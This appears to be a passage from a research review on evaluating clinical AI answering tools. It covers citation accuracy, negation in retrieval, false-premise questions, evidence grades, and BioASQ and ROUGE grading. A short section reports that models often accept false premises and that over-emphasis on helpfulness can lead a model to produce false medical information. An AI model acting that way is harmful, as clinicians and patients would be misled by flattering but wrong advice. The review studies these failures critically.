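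### What is known about clinical products

OpenEvidence does very well at citing references that exist. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, examined all 4,979 references that it returned to 150 prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated and found three attribution errors. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's references, compared with 5 of 33 for ChatGPT-4o, which mostly referred to guidelines in general terms. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of eleven early studies, also reports that OpenEvidence avoided fabricated citations.

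But a reference can exist without supporting the claim it is cited for, and Lotan and colleagues state that they did not test for this. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) did not test for it either in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They took questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence and had 149 physicians compare unlabelled answers from OpenEvidence and three general models. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence on source quality, with wins exceeding losses by 38.8 percentage points. In the main analysis they saw only the text of the answers, without references, so they were judging how well sourced an answer seemed. The results were similar for a smaller group who did see references. Physicians who rated the same pair of answers agreed little more than chance would predict on whether the answers were easy to verify. OpenEvidence also generated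 and sent out the surveys, under a plan agreed with the researchers.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring support, though for a research system. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, they asked physicians to judge each source cited by CORA, a dermatology assistant they built on the open model Llama-4 Scout. On 192 questions with three raters each, physicians found that 60.6% of the sources supported CORA's answer, and 80.2% of the answers had at least one supporting source. The first figure is close to BioGen's, although CORA was answering multiple-choice questions. A similar audit of a commercial product, with physicians opening each paper, would be the most useful addition to this evidence.

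### How well the remedies work

Retrieval can almost eliminate invented references if the system copies each paper's details from its index. Topaz and colleagues recommend this because models that name a real paper often get its other details wrong. Only 51.7% of the references that led to a real paper had a correct list of authors. In most of the others, the model named the first author correctly and invented the rest. Retrieval does much less to ensure that a cited paper supports the statement it is attached to. Most BioGen teams used retrieval, and about four in ten of their citations still did not support the statement.

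Developers can also check each sentence before the clinician sees it. *VerifAI* (2026) describes an open-source search engine that writes an answer with references, then uses a separate model to check the answer's claims against those references. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a method that checks and corrects individual facts, which suits sentences that are only partly supported.

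The weak point in filtering out unsupported statements is the automatic checker. *Med-V1* (2026) compared such checkers on medical answers that experts had labelled. The best, a small model trained for the task, was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 70.3% for GPT-5. If an answer contained ten supported statements and four unsupported ones, a checker that was right three times in four on both kinds would, on average, catch three of the unsupported statements but also flag two or three of the supported ones. Checkers can also be too lenient. If BioGen had used Llama-3.3 to filter answers in 2025, the model would have passed, on average, at least a quarter of all citations against the experts' judgement.

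It may be better to train the model to cite properly in the first place. *MedAgent-R1* compared two models, one rewarded in training only for good outcomes and the other also rewarded for faithful citations. Physicians found no support for 29.9% of the first model's cited claims and 5.2% of the second's. The sample deliberately included extra failures, so neither figure is a normal error rate.

The simplest response to an unsupported sentence is to delete it, but the answer may then omit something the clinician needs. BioGen's results give some idea of how much can be lost, because the organisers also calculated completeness using only the required sentences that had support. Completeness then fell only from 46.3% to 43.1% for the most complete run of 2024, but from 38.2% to 28.8% for the best run from another team, ur-iw, and from 25.1% to 1.4% for the ii_research run. Some of the excluded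 sentences were presumably true and needed, like the clarithromycin warning in the invented answer about gout.

Deletion should therefore be the last resort. The system should first search again, since Zhang and colleagues found that the missing evidence was often in text the model had already read. If the search fails, the system can narrow the sentence to what the source supports, for example by dropping the starting week from the advice on aspirin. The risk of rewriting is that a model can make almost any sentence pass by making it vague. "Dosing may vary between patients" is easy to support but useless to a doctor. A safety warning that still has no source should stay in the answer with a clear note that the system found no evidence for it, because omitting a needed warning can do far more harm than the minute a clinician usually loses to a needless one.

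### Why a supported sentence can still be wrong for the patient

A source can support a statement that is unsafe for a particular patient. If the pregnant woman in the aspirin example is allergic to aspirin, quoting a guideline accurately makes the advice more persuasive but no safer. The source may also be out of date, or it may be a small study that later trials overturned. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether it is adequate for the user's situation, which depends on the study's design, age and population and on the publisher's authority.

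CORA's answers were correct 92.9% of the time when physicians judged that at least one source supported them, and 65.8% of the time when physicians found no supporting source. Support is therefore a useful sign of correctness, but about one supported answer in fourteen was wrong. These errors are harder to catch because a doctor who opens the source will find that it supports the answer.

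## Answers that mislead although they cite real evidence

An answer can report a real paper correctly and still give advice that doesn't fit the patient or rests on much weaker evidence than its wording suggests.

### The wrong patients and the wrong dose

Search engines are better at finding papers on the right topic than papers on the right kind of patient. A paper on a drug names the drug in almost every paragraph but may mention only once that all the participants had healthy kidneys. The drug's name therefore affects the paper's rank most, and the system can pass the paper to the language model as good evidence for a patient on dialysis.

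An answer can also mislead by citing evidence from the wrong country. *OpenEvidence*, a Canadian review of the product, reports that the product's default answers often assume the user practises in the United States, and that users must specify otherwise to get results suited to Canada. The review's test question was about cervical screening for patients aged 18 to 30. Countries start screening at different ages, so an accurate summary of an American guideline can be wrong for a doctor in Canada. This should be one of the easier faults to fix, because a product can ask its users once where they practise.

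Doses are more dangerous, because a number means little without the condition, the unit and the schedule. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, often about 15 mg, and some have died after taking it daily by mistake. Some cancer treatments use more than a hundred times as much, so a dose copied correctly from a cancer paper could be fatal for a patient with arthritis. A slip from micrograms to milligrams multiplies a dose by a thousand. A doctor who opens the source can catch a changed unit, but catching a dose meant for another disease also requires noticing which patients the paper studied.

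Some of the evidence on dosing errors comes from companies with a product to sell. Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, reports that Doximity found frequent dosing errors in general AI models and that its own dose-checking tool was more accurate. General models may well make many such errors, but someone independent should repeat the comparison because Doximity released it and sells the tool that did better.

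### What the Wisconsin study found

Pharmacists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that OpenEvidence made mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose. When they asked it about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that did not apply to the question. The UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes the study, which Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues published in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy*.

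The team also reviewed earlier research on OpenEvidence. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from Wisconsin's health science librarians, notes that this research had largely overlooked errors in how the product summarises its sources. Lotan and colleagues, for example, did not look for them in their audit.

A single answer recommending a dangerous dose shows that the product can make this error, but not how often it does. That is enough to justify Bergsbaken's advice to use such tools alongside other resources. The researchers chose specific questions about drug treatment, and testers who look for weak points usually find more errors than they would with a random sample of doctors' questions.

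A failed attempt to reproduce the error would also not prove that the company had fixed it, because the answers change. The Canadian reviewers ran the same question on the same account a month apart, and the second answer included ten new references.

Even a very rare error matters when so many doctors use the same system. More than 690,000 US physicians were using OpenEvidence by July 2026. If each asked one question a day and one answer in 100,000 contained a dangerous dose, together they would receive about seven such answers a day.

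### Questions with a false premise

An answer sometimes misleads because the question rests on a doubtful assumption. A clinician who asks "How long should I give antibiotics for this patient's acute bronchitis?" assumes that the patient needs them, although viruses cause most cases. The system will search for papers on antibiotics and bronchitis, and its answer can cite them accurately without addressing the more important issue of whether to prescribe antibiotics at all.

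*Negation is Not Semantic*, a paper from a GE HealthCare team, describes how versions of the team's system answered the BioGen question "Why are genetically modified foods bad?" The question came from a patient who had heard that these foods harm health. An early version, built on Llama-2, began "There are several reasons why genetically modified food is bad" and cited a paper. A version built on GPT-4o rejected the premise but gave no reference. The final version opened with a neutral, referenced sentence about what the foods are designed to do. The team counts this as a success, but that sentence doesn't tell the patient whether the fear is justified.

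Newer models still often accept false premises. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models on questions that assumed something false, some more forcefully than others. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were 2% to 11% more accurate than other models, but they failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false assumptions. The force of the wording still affected the results, so a doctor who sounds certain may get a different answer from one who asks tentatively. The questions covered health, science and general knowledge, so the rate for doctors' questions alone could be higher or lower.

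One likely cause is that developers train models to be helpful. *When helpfulness backfires* examines how too much emphasis on helpfulness can lead a model to comply with a request even when that produces false medical information. Retrieval doesn't remove the problem, because the system builds its search from the question, including any false assumption in it.

*MedRedFlag* (2026) takes its cases from real exchanges in which a physician redirected a patient instead of simply answering. The researchers used a language model to extract the false or unsafe assumptions that the physician had corrected. A similar collection of clinicians' questions would be more useful for judging products such as OpenEvidence. Doctors probably make fewer basic mistakes than patients, but they also ask about fields outside their own.

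Checking the premise before answering is an obvious remedy, but *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checking makes answers to ordinary questions worse. A test containing only false-premise questions could miss this harm. In the paper's test of such questions, the model judge scores only how an answer deals with the false claim, not whether it is otherwise helpful. Developers therefore need to test the same system on questions with sound premises too, and count how often it objects to them.

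### Why search handles "not" badly

A missing "not" can reverse an instruction, as in the metoprolol example. Negation also causes problems earlier, when the system searches for evidence. Dense retrieval compares texts using numbers that mostly reflect their topics. "Drug X reduces deaths" and "Drug X does not reduce deaths" share a drug, an outcome and nearly all their words, so their numbers are similar. A search engine should return both, since both answer the question of whether drug X reduces deaths, but it can't distinguish the one that supports a claim from the one that contradicts it. If papers that support the claim are much more common, the few that contradict it may never reach the language model.

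Systems lose qualifiers in the same way. In the GE HealthCare team's example, one study finds that a biological marker correlates with a disease, and another finds no association after adjusting for other factors. The team says standard systems typically rank the first study too high and ignore the second.

Keyword search has its own weakness, because BM25 favours rare words, and "no" and "not" are among the commonest in English.

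The team compared five methods on SciFact, a collection of 5,183 abstracts with labelled claims. The team used 124 claims that an abstract supports and 64 that an abstract contradicts. The table gives mean reciprocal ranks, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Search method | Finding support | Finding contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| Keywords and similarity together | 0.859 | 0.385 |
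| Similarity, with 25 negative rewordings of each query | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Similarity, with a negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| Keywords, with a negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |

The team recommends keyword search, but its results suggest that good performance depended mostly on the filter, which keeps only sentences that contain one of 23 common negative patterns, such as "no evidence of". Both kinds of search did well with the filter, and keyword search did badly without it. However, the filtered methods examined 1,000 abstracts for each claim and plain keyword search only 500, so part of the difference may come from the larger number of abstracts.

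The team also found that checking abstracts one sentence at a time, rather than as a whole, improved the detection of contradictions 4.8-fold, probably because the disagreement is often in a single sentence.

The filter misses contradictions that contain no negative word. For example, it would discard "Deaths rose in the treated group," which contradicts the claim that a drug reduces deaths.

Results from the whole of PubMed also suggest that similarity search is not the only reason systems miss papers that contradict a claim. In *TREC BioGen 2025*, Lunardi, Zamolo and colleagues found that similarity search retrieved slightly more of these papers than keyword search, but recall was very low for both, at 9% and 3% respectively. Checking separately whether each paper agrees with the claim probably matters more than the choice of search method.

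Lunardi and colleagues also count the higher share of contradictory citations in similarity search's written answers (6% to 7%, compared with 1% to 2%) as an advantage. This is doubtful, because a reader would reasonably call such a citation a mistake.

### Looking for papers that disagree

In 2025, BioGen made the search for contradictions a separate task. In Task A, Gupta and colleagues gave teams the 194 sentences of the expert-curated answers reused from 2024. One was that stress management, or an hour with dogs, can lower cortisol. Teams also received some slightly outdated supporting references. For each sentence, a system could return up to three new papers that supported it and up to three that contradicted it, and contradictions had priority.

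Seven teams submitted 24 runs. The table shows the F1 scores for five of those runs and the organisers' baseline. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Run | Support | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| CLaC, best on support | 67.7 | 4.6 |
| InfoLab, strong on both | 67.2 | 14.2 |
| SIB, best run on support | 58.9 | 0 |
| GE HealthCare | 53.5 | 8.6 |
| InfoLab, best on contradiction | 53.4 | 15.7 |
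| Organisers' baseline | 44.3 | 4.7 |

The language model Llama-3.3 produced the labels used for these scores, and the organisers treated those labels as correct. This is a particular worry for contradictions, because in Task B Llama-3.3 found only about a third as many contradictory citations as the experts did.

The gap between the two columns also exaggerates the difficulty, because some sentences may have no contradicting paper to find. For example, one of the organisers' sample answers states that the tonsils belong to the lymphatic system, which no study is likely to dispute. The scoring appears to give every system zero for such sentences. One InfoLab run scored 0.52 out of 100 on precision, recall and F1 for contradictions, which matches one sentence in 194, so the organisers seem to have averaged over all the sentences. A perfect system would then score well below 100, but how far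 below is unknown.

SciFact doesn't have this problem, since each of its 64 contradicted claims has a known opposing abstract. Plain keyword search still did very badly on it. So opposing evidence is hard to find, but a score of 14 in Task A doesn't mean the system missed 86% of the disagreement in the literature.

Experts checked a smaller sample of 244 abstracts on ten questions, using one run from each team and the baseline. They accepted few of the supposed contradictions, and none from three of the eight runs. The baseline did best, with a precision of 8.3% and a recall of 10%, where recall counted a sentence as a success if the experts accepted at least one paper for it. Because scores were averaged over ten questions, a recall of 10% is equivalent to full recall on one question and none on the rest, so the ranking of the teams means little. Support was much easier to find. The two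 best runs reached a precision of 68.3% when the experts counted partial support, though one of them, GE HealthCare's, fell to 38.3% when they required full support.

These results matter for ordinary answers because a language model can't report a disagreement that is missing from the papers it receives. GE HealthCare's answer-writing system instructed GPT-4o to state conflicts between papers explicitly, but the team ran out of time to add a search for contradictions. GPT-4o therefore received only papers from the search for supporting evidence. When Llama-3.3 checked the system's citations, it found none that contradicted the sentences they were attached to. A system can get this result by never looking for opposing evidence, although the team presents it as a strength.

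A better design would search twice, once for evidence supporting the draft answer and once for evidence against it. The second search needs its own filter and a reserved share of the word limit, or the model will drop the opposing trial to make room. The second search will also raise false alarms. Clinicians who find that a warning about conflicting evidence was wrong will soon stop reading such warnings, so the system should name the opposing study and state its findings.

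### Old, retracted and weak studies

A search score based on topic doesn't account for a paper's age, so an old trial can match a question perfectly even if a later guideline has reversed its conclusion. The GE HealthCare team acknowledges that its system doesn't favour recent studies. *Behind the Magic*, an opinion article in Sensible Medicine on AI tools for clinicians, describes citations from 2011 and none from the last two years as a warning sign. This test is quick but crude, because an old trial is still the best evidence for some settled questions. Simply favouring new papers would let a small recent study displace a large older one.

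Retracted papers are harder to handle because the text given to a model usually stays the same after the journal withdraws the paper. PubMed marks retractions, but a system that searches a stored copy has only the marks that existed when the copy was made. BioGen's 2025 collection ran to about the end of 2024, so a paper retracted in 2025 would have no retraction mark in it. A system can easily fix this by checking the current status of every paper just before it displays the answer. Later papers can also repeat the withdrawn result without being marked themselves, and finding them requires someone to trace which reviews and guidelines relied on the retracted study.

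Answers can also mislead more subtly, by presenting weak and strong studies in the same way. Most answers cite a randomised trial with 10,000 patients and a report on three patients with the same style of reference number. A doctor can tell them apart by opening both, but the answer may describe their findings with equal certainty. OpenEvidence (2026) describes it as a well-known limitation of AI systems that they fail to convey differences in quality when they summarise several sources.

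Scoring rules can make answers sound more confident than the evidence allows. BioGen's 2024 assessors counted remarks about a lack of information as unnecessary, so a system could score worse if its answers mentioned that the evidence was limited.

The article in Sensible Medicine advises doctors to be suspicious of an unhedged answer on a topic they know is contested, since the search has probably missed the debate. This is good advice for a specialist, but a doctor working outside a familiar field may not know that a debate exists. A specific limitation, such as "the only trial had 40 patients and lasted six weeks", would help that doctor. It takes up little more room than "more research is needed", which wouldn't help if it were added to every answer.

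Public chatbots also have this problem. epocrates' *Confident answers, shaky facts* (2026) summarises an audit of 250 answers from five public chatbots, which often gave misleading or incomplete guidance. It lists nutrition, stem cell therapies and performance supplements as high-risk areas. The results can't be applied directly to tools that search the medical literature for doctors.

### Evidence grades beside the answer

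In July 2026, OpenEvidence introduced EvidenceGrade, a feature meant to show how strong the evidence behind an answer is. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence* gives the company's account of how it works. The system first checks whether the question is suitable for grading, then scores every retrieved paper for quality, certainty and relevance. A model assesses the strength of the study designs, the consistency and precision of the results, and how directly they apply to the question, and the system displays a letter grade.

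| Grade | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
| A | The best achievable designs for the question, such as randomised trials, rigorous reviews, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limits, such as modest sample sizes |
| C | Weaker sources, such as expert opinion, or stronger designs with several serious limits |
| D | Case reports, laboratory and animal work, or reasoning from a drug's mechanism |
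| U | No grade possible |

Grading the evidence is a sensible response to answers that cite weak studies in a confident tone. A doctor can see a D at a glance instead of opening several papers to learn that the evidence is weak. If the model judges directness well, the grade should also fall when the studied patients differ from those the question is about.

The feature adapts GRADE, the method that the World Health Organization and most major guideline groups use. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* lists five reasons to lower confidence in evidence: risk of bias, imprecision, inconsistency, indirectness and publication bias. The company's account of its feature doesn't mention publication bias, which arises when studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. A system that reads only published papers would have trouble detecting it.

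The company's A grade could also mislead because it differs from GRADE, which rates confidence in the evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. Strength reflects whether almost all patients would choose the treatment. Guideline panels sometimes strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence, for example when a disease is life-threatening and nothing else works. If a strong recommendation is enough to earn an A, the grade will sometimes hide how uncertain the evidence is.

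The grade also depends on what the search finds. If the system retrieves three trials that agree and misses two that don't, the evidence will look consistent and the grade will be too high. Task A's results suggest this could happen often. A grade of A could then make a one-sided answer more persuasive than it would be ungraded.

A single evidence grade can't describe every claim in a paragraph. Strong trials may show that a drug works while the advice on its dose in kidney failure rests on a few case reports. An A beside the whole answer would tempt a doctor to trust the dose as well. The grade also doesn't protect against errors in reporting the evidence. If the model drops a "not" or turns micrograms into milligrams, the grade stays the same because it reflects only the strength of the underlying trials.

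OpenEvidence calls its letter-grade feature a starting point, and its announcement includes no test results. The first test should compare the letter grades with those that trained reviewers give independently to the same questions after running their own searches. Reviewers who graded only the papers the system found would miss any opposing trials that it missed. A second test should plant known faults, such as a retracted trial or a study of the wrong age group, and count how often the grade falls. A third should give doctors the same answers with and without grades, including some wrong answers marked A, and record what they decide to prescribe.

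## How experts write ideal answers and grade systems against them

How well BioASQ detects omissions and misleading statements depends on the experts who write its ideal answers and grade the systems' paragraphs.

### From a question to an ideal answer

BioASQ's experts work in universities, hospitals and research institutes in Europe, in fields from psychiatry to protein evolution. Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues (2023), in *BioASQ-QA*, count 21 who had helped to build the question collection, seven of them much more actively than the rest. Their instructions go back to *Tutorials and Guidelines* (Malakasiotis, Androutsopoulos and colleagues, 2013), and BioASQ's *Task 13B Guidelines* still referred participants to that document in 2025. With a few later changes, the expert's steps are:

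1. Write a question from your own work that makes sense without any other context.
2. List the relevant terms, including synonyms.
3. Search PubMed with those terms. A suitable question brings up roughly 10 to 60 papers.
4. Choose enough papers to answer the question with confidence.
5. Mark every passage in them that helps to answer it, in whole sentences, even if several passages repeat one fact.
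6. Search again if the evidence is too thin. If it stays too thin, or the answer turns out to be controversial, drop the question.
7. Write the exact answer, if the question has one.
8. Write the ideal answer, a paragraph for other experts in the same field.

The expert may reword, shorten and combine the marked passages, but must rely on them and not on personal experience. The ideal answer can be at most 200 words and is often much shorter. If the expert thinks the exact answer is enough, the ideal answer can repeat it, so the ideal answer to a yes/no question can be just "yes".

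Tsatsaronis and colleagues give an example from the first competition: "Which human genes are more commonly related to craniosynostosis?" In craniosynostosis, the bones of a baby's skull join too early. The first of the ideal answer's two sentences lists a family of growth factor receptor genes, chiefly FGFR3 and, "to a lesser extent", FGFR1 and FGFR2. The second covers forms that involve extra copies of the gene MSX2 or mutations in NELL-1.

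The expert also wrote an exact answer, a list of six names, that doesn't match the paragraph. The list includes RECQL4 and SOX6, which the paragraph leaves out, but omits NELL-1, which the paragraph includes. Neither mentions TWIST1, although mutations in that gene cause Saethre-Chotzen syndrome, one of the more common inherited forms of the condition. A system that correctly named TWIST1 could lose marks if the expert graded strictly by the reference.

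### What experts add after the systems have answered

BioASQ lets experts fill gaps in the reference material after they see what the systems found. They add relevant papers and snippets they had missed, add names and synonyms to the exact answers, and can revise their ideal answers. Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues (2025) explain in *Overview of BioASQ Tasks 13b and Synergy13 in CLEF2025* that the final retrieval scores use this enriched material. For example, if a system names the gene TWIST1 and an expert confirms the claim, the expert can add the gene to the reference.

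The first version of the reference needs this help because it is based on few papers. BioASQ used to ask experts to find every relevant paper, which proved unrealistic, and since 2016 it has asked only for enough papers to answer the question. In 2026, experts initially selected an average of 3.4 to 5.25 papers per question, depending on the round.

Enrichment adds a missing fact to the reference only if at least one system includes that fact and the expert notices it. A warning that every system omits stays out of the reference unless the expert thinks of it independently. BioGen's completeness score can also miss such omissions.

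The amount of reading also makes it hard for experts to notice details. In 2013, Balikas, Partalas and colleagues planned in *Evaluation Framework Specifications* for experts to grade only a sample of the paragraphs. For 2026, Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues planned in *BioASQ at CLEF2026* for experts to assess every response. Teams made 560 submissions that year in the two answering phases, and each submission covered one of the four rounds. If every submission included a paragraph for every question in its round, the expert responsible for a question had about 140 paragraphs to grade for it. Many were probably near-duplicates, since teams can enter several versions of one system, but similar paragraphs make it easier to miss the one sentence that differs.

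### The four scales

The official ranking of the paragraphs depends on four scores that experts assign by hand, each from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The definitions below follow Balikas and colleagues, and the last column matches the scores to the three faults.

| Scale | What earns a high score | Fault it can register |
|---|---|---|
| Information recall | The answer reports all the necessary information | Omission |
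| Information precision | The answer reports nothing irrelevant | An unsupported or misleading statement, but only if the expert spots it and counts it as irrelevant |
| Information repetition | The answer does not repeat itself | None |
| Readability | The answer is fluent and easy to read | None |

This method assesses omissions best. The expert decides what each question requires, which is more sensible than BioGen's fixed ten aspects. But a score of 4 for recall doesn't show whether the answer omitted a minor detail or the most important warning.

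Unsupported statements can easily go unpenalized, because none of the scales covers sources. GPT-4o's answer about the safest dose of ibuprofen cited a study that had not examined safety, but an expert who agreed with the dose would have had no reason to score it below 5 on any of the four scales.

Misleading answers can also go unpenalized, because there is no scale for correctness and a false sentence about the right drug is not obviously irrelevant. If an answer doesn't mention that a trial excluded patients with kidney failure, an expert who notices that the exclusion matters might lower the score for recall, but one who doesn't will give the answer full marks.

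No scale measures likely harm to a patient either. For example, two answers about methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis could each have four sound sentences and a fifth that doesn't belong. The fifth sentence might be about the drug's history in one answer, while in the other it says to take the drug every day instead of once a week, which can be fatal. Because each answer has one misplaced sentence, both could get 4 for precision and, with 5 on the other scales, average 4.75.

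Most experts would surely penalize the second answer more, but they have no rule for how much, and the published score would not show the reason. Krithara and colleagues report averages above 4 for the best systems, but a system with such an average could still occasionally produce a dangerous sentence.

Two of the four scales, repetition and readability, also measure writing more than content. Repetition was a common fault in extracted answers, where sentences copied from different papers often made the same point. Current language models write fluently and can merge such sentences, so good marks on these two scales are now not very informative. A fifth scale for likely harm would be more useful. BioGen's assessors already label harmful sentences, and adding the scale would take little extra work because the experts read every paragraph anyway.

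### One expert behind each answer

One expert, or occasionally a pair, writes each question and its ideal answer, and the same person should grade the systems' answers. Nobody knows better what the question was meant to find out, but an expert who overlooked a fact when writing the answer can easily overlook it again when grading. The grading screen shows the expert's own paragraph at the top, which may make a different but equally good answer look worse.

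BioASQ avoids many disagreements between experts by dropping controversial questions. A second expert seldom writes an answer to the remaining questions, so most disagreements about them are never discovered.

The organisers have looked for disagreement in small samples. In the first year, they formed five pairs of experts from the same or similar fields, and the members of each pair independently answered at least five questions. One question was how people inherit nemaline myopathy, a muscle disease. Malakasiotis and colleagues show that one expert marked four passages and the other only two. Both found evidence for dominant inheritance (one faulty copy of a gene is enough) and for recessive inheritance (both copies must be faulty). Only the first expert marked a sentence suggesting that people with one copy of a recessive gene may also show signs of the disease.

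Across the first six years, paired experts agreed poorly on which papers and snippets to choose, with average F1 scores below 50%. They agreed much better on the ideal answers. According to Krithara and colleagues, the experts reached the same or very similar answers by different routes. This suggests that the content of an ideal answer doesn't depend heavily on which papers its writer found.

However, the organisers measured this agreement by having experts' paragraphs scored on the four scales. High scores show that experts accept one another's answers, but not that two experts would give the same system answer the same marks, which matters more for ranking systems. The right test is to have more than one expert grade the same system answers, as Balikas and colleagues planned to do for a sample. The experts may not agree closely, given how often the two clinicians in *OmitEHR* disagreed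 about which omissions mattered.

### Abstracts only, and answers that age

Since 2016, experts have worked only from abstracts, because the full text of most papers was not freely available. They also can't draw on personal experience, so ideal answers can omit useful knowledge. A cardiologist may know that patients with kidney failure need a lower dose of a drug, but can't include this unless one of the selected abstracts mentions it. Without the dose, the answer would probably fall short of what Tsatsaronis and colleagues mean by "ideal", which is what a scientist would expect from a colleague.

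The ban is meant to let anyone trace an ideal answer back to published evidence. But it creates a problem when a system reads the full paper and includes the dose, because a generous expert will welcome the addition and a strict one will mark it down as unnecessary.

Ideal answers also go out of date, because experts rely on the papers available when they write and later trials can overturn their conclusions. This matters little in the competition, where the questions are new each year. It matters more for developers, who build and test their systems on a collection of old questions that had reached 5,729 by 2026, with some answers dating from 2013. A system that gives current treatment advice may look wrong when compared with outdated answers, and a system trained on them may repeat advice that doctors have abandoned.

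### Synergy: judging answers as the evidence grows

BioASQ has a separate task, Synergy, for questions whose answers are still changing. It began in late 2020 with COVID-19 and now covers other developing topics. Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *BioASQ Synergy*. Experts ask questions without knowing whether an answer exists. The systems first return papers and snippets, and the expert marks the relevant ones. Once there is enough evidence, the expert declares the question ready, and systems can submit paragraph answers in the next round. The expert judges these, and every team receives the feedback. Each edition has four rounds, about two weeks apart, and a question can stay open from one edition to the next.

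One question asked about the complications of the nasal swab test for COVID-19. By mid-2021, the systems had identified six. In the next edition, which began that December, they also found fainting and asystole, in which the heart stops beating. An expert grading in June could fairly have given full marks for recall to an answer that lacked the most dangerous complication. Experts seem to expect answers to change, since they closed only about 12% of questions after the first satisfactory answer.

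Synergy also shows that one question can have many good answers. For a question about how the virus disturbs blood clotting, the expert accepted six different paragraphs in one round and 24 more by the end of the third edition. A single ideal answer can't represent all thirty, so a grader must be willing to accept a different approach.

Nentidis and colleagues report that in 2026, experts found at least one system answer good enough to serve as the reference for 48 of 66 questions (73%). In 2025, the figure was about 47% of 74 questions. The rise may not reflect better systems, because 27 of the 2025 questions were left over from the previous edition, compared with three in 2026, and questions that stay open for a year are probably harder.

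The 73% figure counts every question on which any of the 18 systems that took part in 2026 satisfied the expert in any round, so it doesn't show what a clinician could expect from one product. If twelve systems each had a 10% chance of success on a question, and their results were independent, at least one would succeed 72% of the time. Real systems tend to fail on the same questions, so their individual success rates were probably higher than 10%, but the published figure doesn't show what they were.

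In a questionnaire after the first three editions, the experts were less satisfied with the paragraphs than one would expect from the top scores. Krithara and colleagues explain that the experts had read every system's answers, whereas the published scores were those of the best systems. The experts also wanted information about the quality and reliability of the sources, which the four scales don't measure. Because experts' standards differ, the organisers see Synergy mainly as a research tool and don't present it as an objective test.

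### What the method does well

The strongest argument for BioASQ is its independence. Experts write their first ideal answers before they see any system's answers, and the competing teams have no part in the grading. By contrast, Doximity tested its own dose-checking tool, and OpenEvidence surveyed doctors about its own product. BioASQ does have commercial sponsors, and in 2025 they included the publisher Elsevier, which sells an answering system for clinicians but doesn't write the ideal answers.

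Teams also have only 24 hours to answer new questions, so they can't spend weeks adjusting a system to suit those questions. The four scales have stayed the same since 2013, and the questions and ideal answers are public. Unlike with a company's private test, other researchers can run a new system on the questions and dispute a reference answer, as with the craniosynostosis genes.

Repeating the grading is harder because it takes an expert's time and judgement. The experts also change between years. In 2026, 64% of the questions came from new contributors, and the organisers suggest this may explain lower retrieval scores. A change in the paragraphs' scores between years could likewise come from the experts, the questions or the systems.

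Finally, the questions come from people who wanted to know the answers, unlike exam questions or questions researchers generate from a guideline. The useful evidence for an expert's question can be spread across several papers, none of which uses the question's wording.

### How far the questions resemble bedside ones

Much of the experts' work is research, and their questions reflect this. One sample question in the guidelines by Malakasiotis and colleagues is about whether certain stretches of DNA lie where cells start to copy genes. Another, about the treatment of infectious mononucleosis (glandular fever), could come from a family doctor. The original instructions required every expert to write at least ten questions of each type, so the mix of types reflects BioASQ's design rather than how often clinicians ask each kind.

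The rules remove many of the questions that clinicians find hardest. A broad question about treating high blood pressure would bring up far more than 60 papers, and one about a rare drug interaction might bring up only two case reports. Experts must also drop questions with controversial answers or too little evidence, although doctors still have to treat patients whose cases raise them. The main competition therefore doesn't test whether a system can identify questions that have no known answer. Synergy accepts open questions, but its systems write paragraphs only after an expert has decided that there is enough evidence.

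BioASQ's questions also contain little about individual patients. The doctor who asked about nivolumab in *First, do NOHARM* had to decide whether one patient could have the next dose. A typical BioASQ question about the drug would be how often it causes severe infusion reactions. A system could answer that perfectly from abstracts without helping the doctor decide.

Experts write ideal answers for others in their field, who already know the usual doses and dangers and may not need a reminder. But clinicians often turn to an answering system because a question lies outside their field, so leaving out a warning that BioASQ's intended reader might not need could harm a family doctor's patient.

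BioASQ could better reflect clinical practice by asking its hospital experts to write down every question that arises during a week on the wards, including those the literature can't answer. For some of these questions, the ideal answer would be that no good evidence exists, and a system that gave a confident recommendation would lose marks.

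## Scoring answers by the words they share with an ideal answer

BioASQ's experts need months to grade the paragraphs by hand, but a developer who has changed one setting wants to know the same day whether the answers improved. A program can score the answers faster by comparing each one with the ideal answer. The usual scores, called ROUGE, count the words or word sequences that the two texts share.

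### How ROUGE works

BioASQ publishes two versions. The simpler one, ROUGE-2, counts pairs of neighbouring words. The phrase "check the INR" contains two pairs, "check the" and "the INR". The program lists the pairs in both texts, counts those they share and calculates three figures:

recall = shared pairs ÷ all pairs in the ideal answer

precision = shared pairs ÷ all pairs in the system answer

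F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

All three scores range from 0 to 1. A pair that occurs once in the ideal answer can count only once, so a system gains nothing by repeating it. Recall alone favours long answers, because extra text can add matches but never remove them. F1 corrects for this by also lowering the score when much of the system's answer has no match.

ROUGE-SU4 counts shared single words as well as shared pairs of words. The two words of a pair must come in the same order in both answers, but they can have up to four other words between them. An answer that inserts an adjective therefore loses less than it would under ROUGE-2.

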